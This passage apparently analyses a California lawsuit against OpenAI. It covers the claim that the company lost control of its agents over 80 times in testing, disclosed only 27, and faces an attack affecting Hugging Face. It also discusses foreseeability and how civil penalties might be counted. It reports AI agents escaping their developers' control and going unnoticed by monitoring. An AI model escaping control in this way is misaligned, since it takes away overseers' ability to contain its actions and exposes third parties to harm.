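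The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total is relevant to whether OpenAI was open with the public, but to judge whether the attack was foreseeable, a court also needs to know how many of the incidents OpenAI had discovered, or could have discovered, before the attack began. An escape that someone reported in June gave the company a warning, while one that investigators found in old logs in September shows only what better monitoring might have caught.

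California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents once each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer deceived by misleading safety claims, the total could reach $5 billion for a million customers. Neither sum would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.
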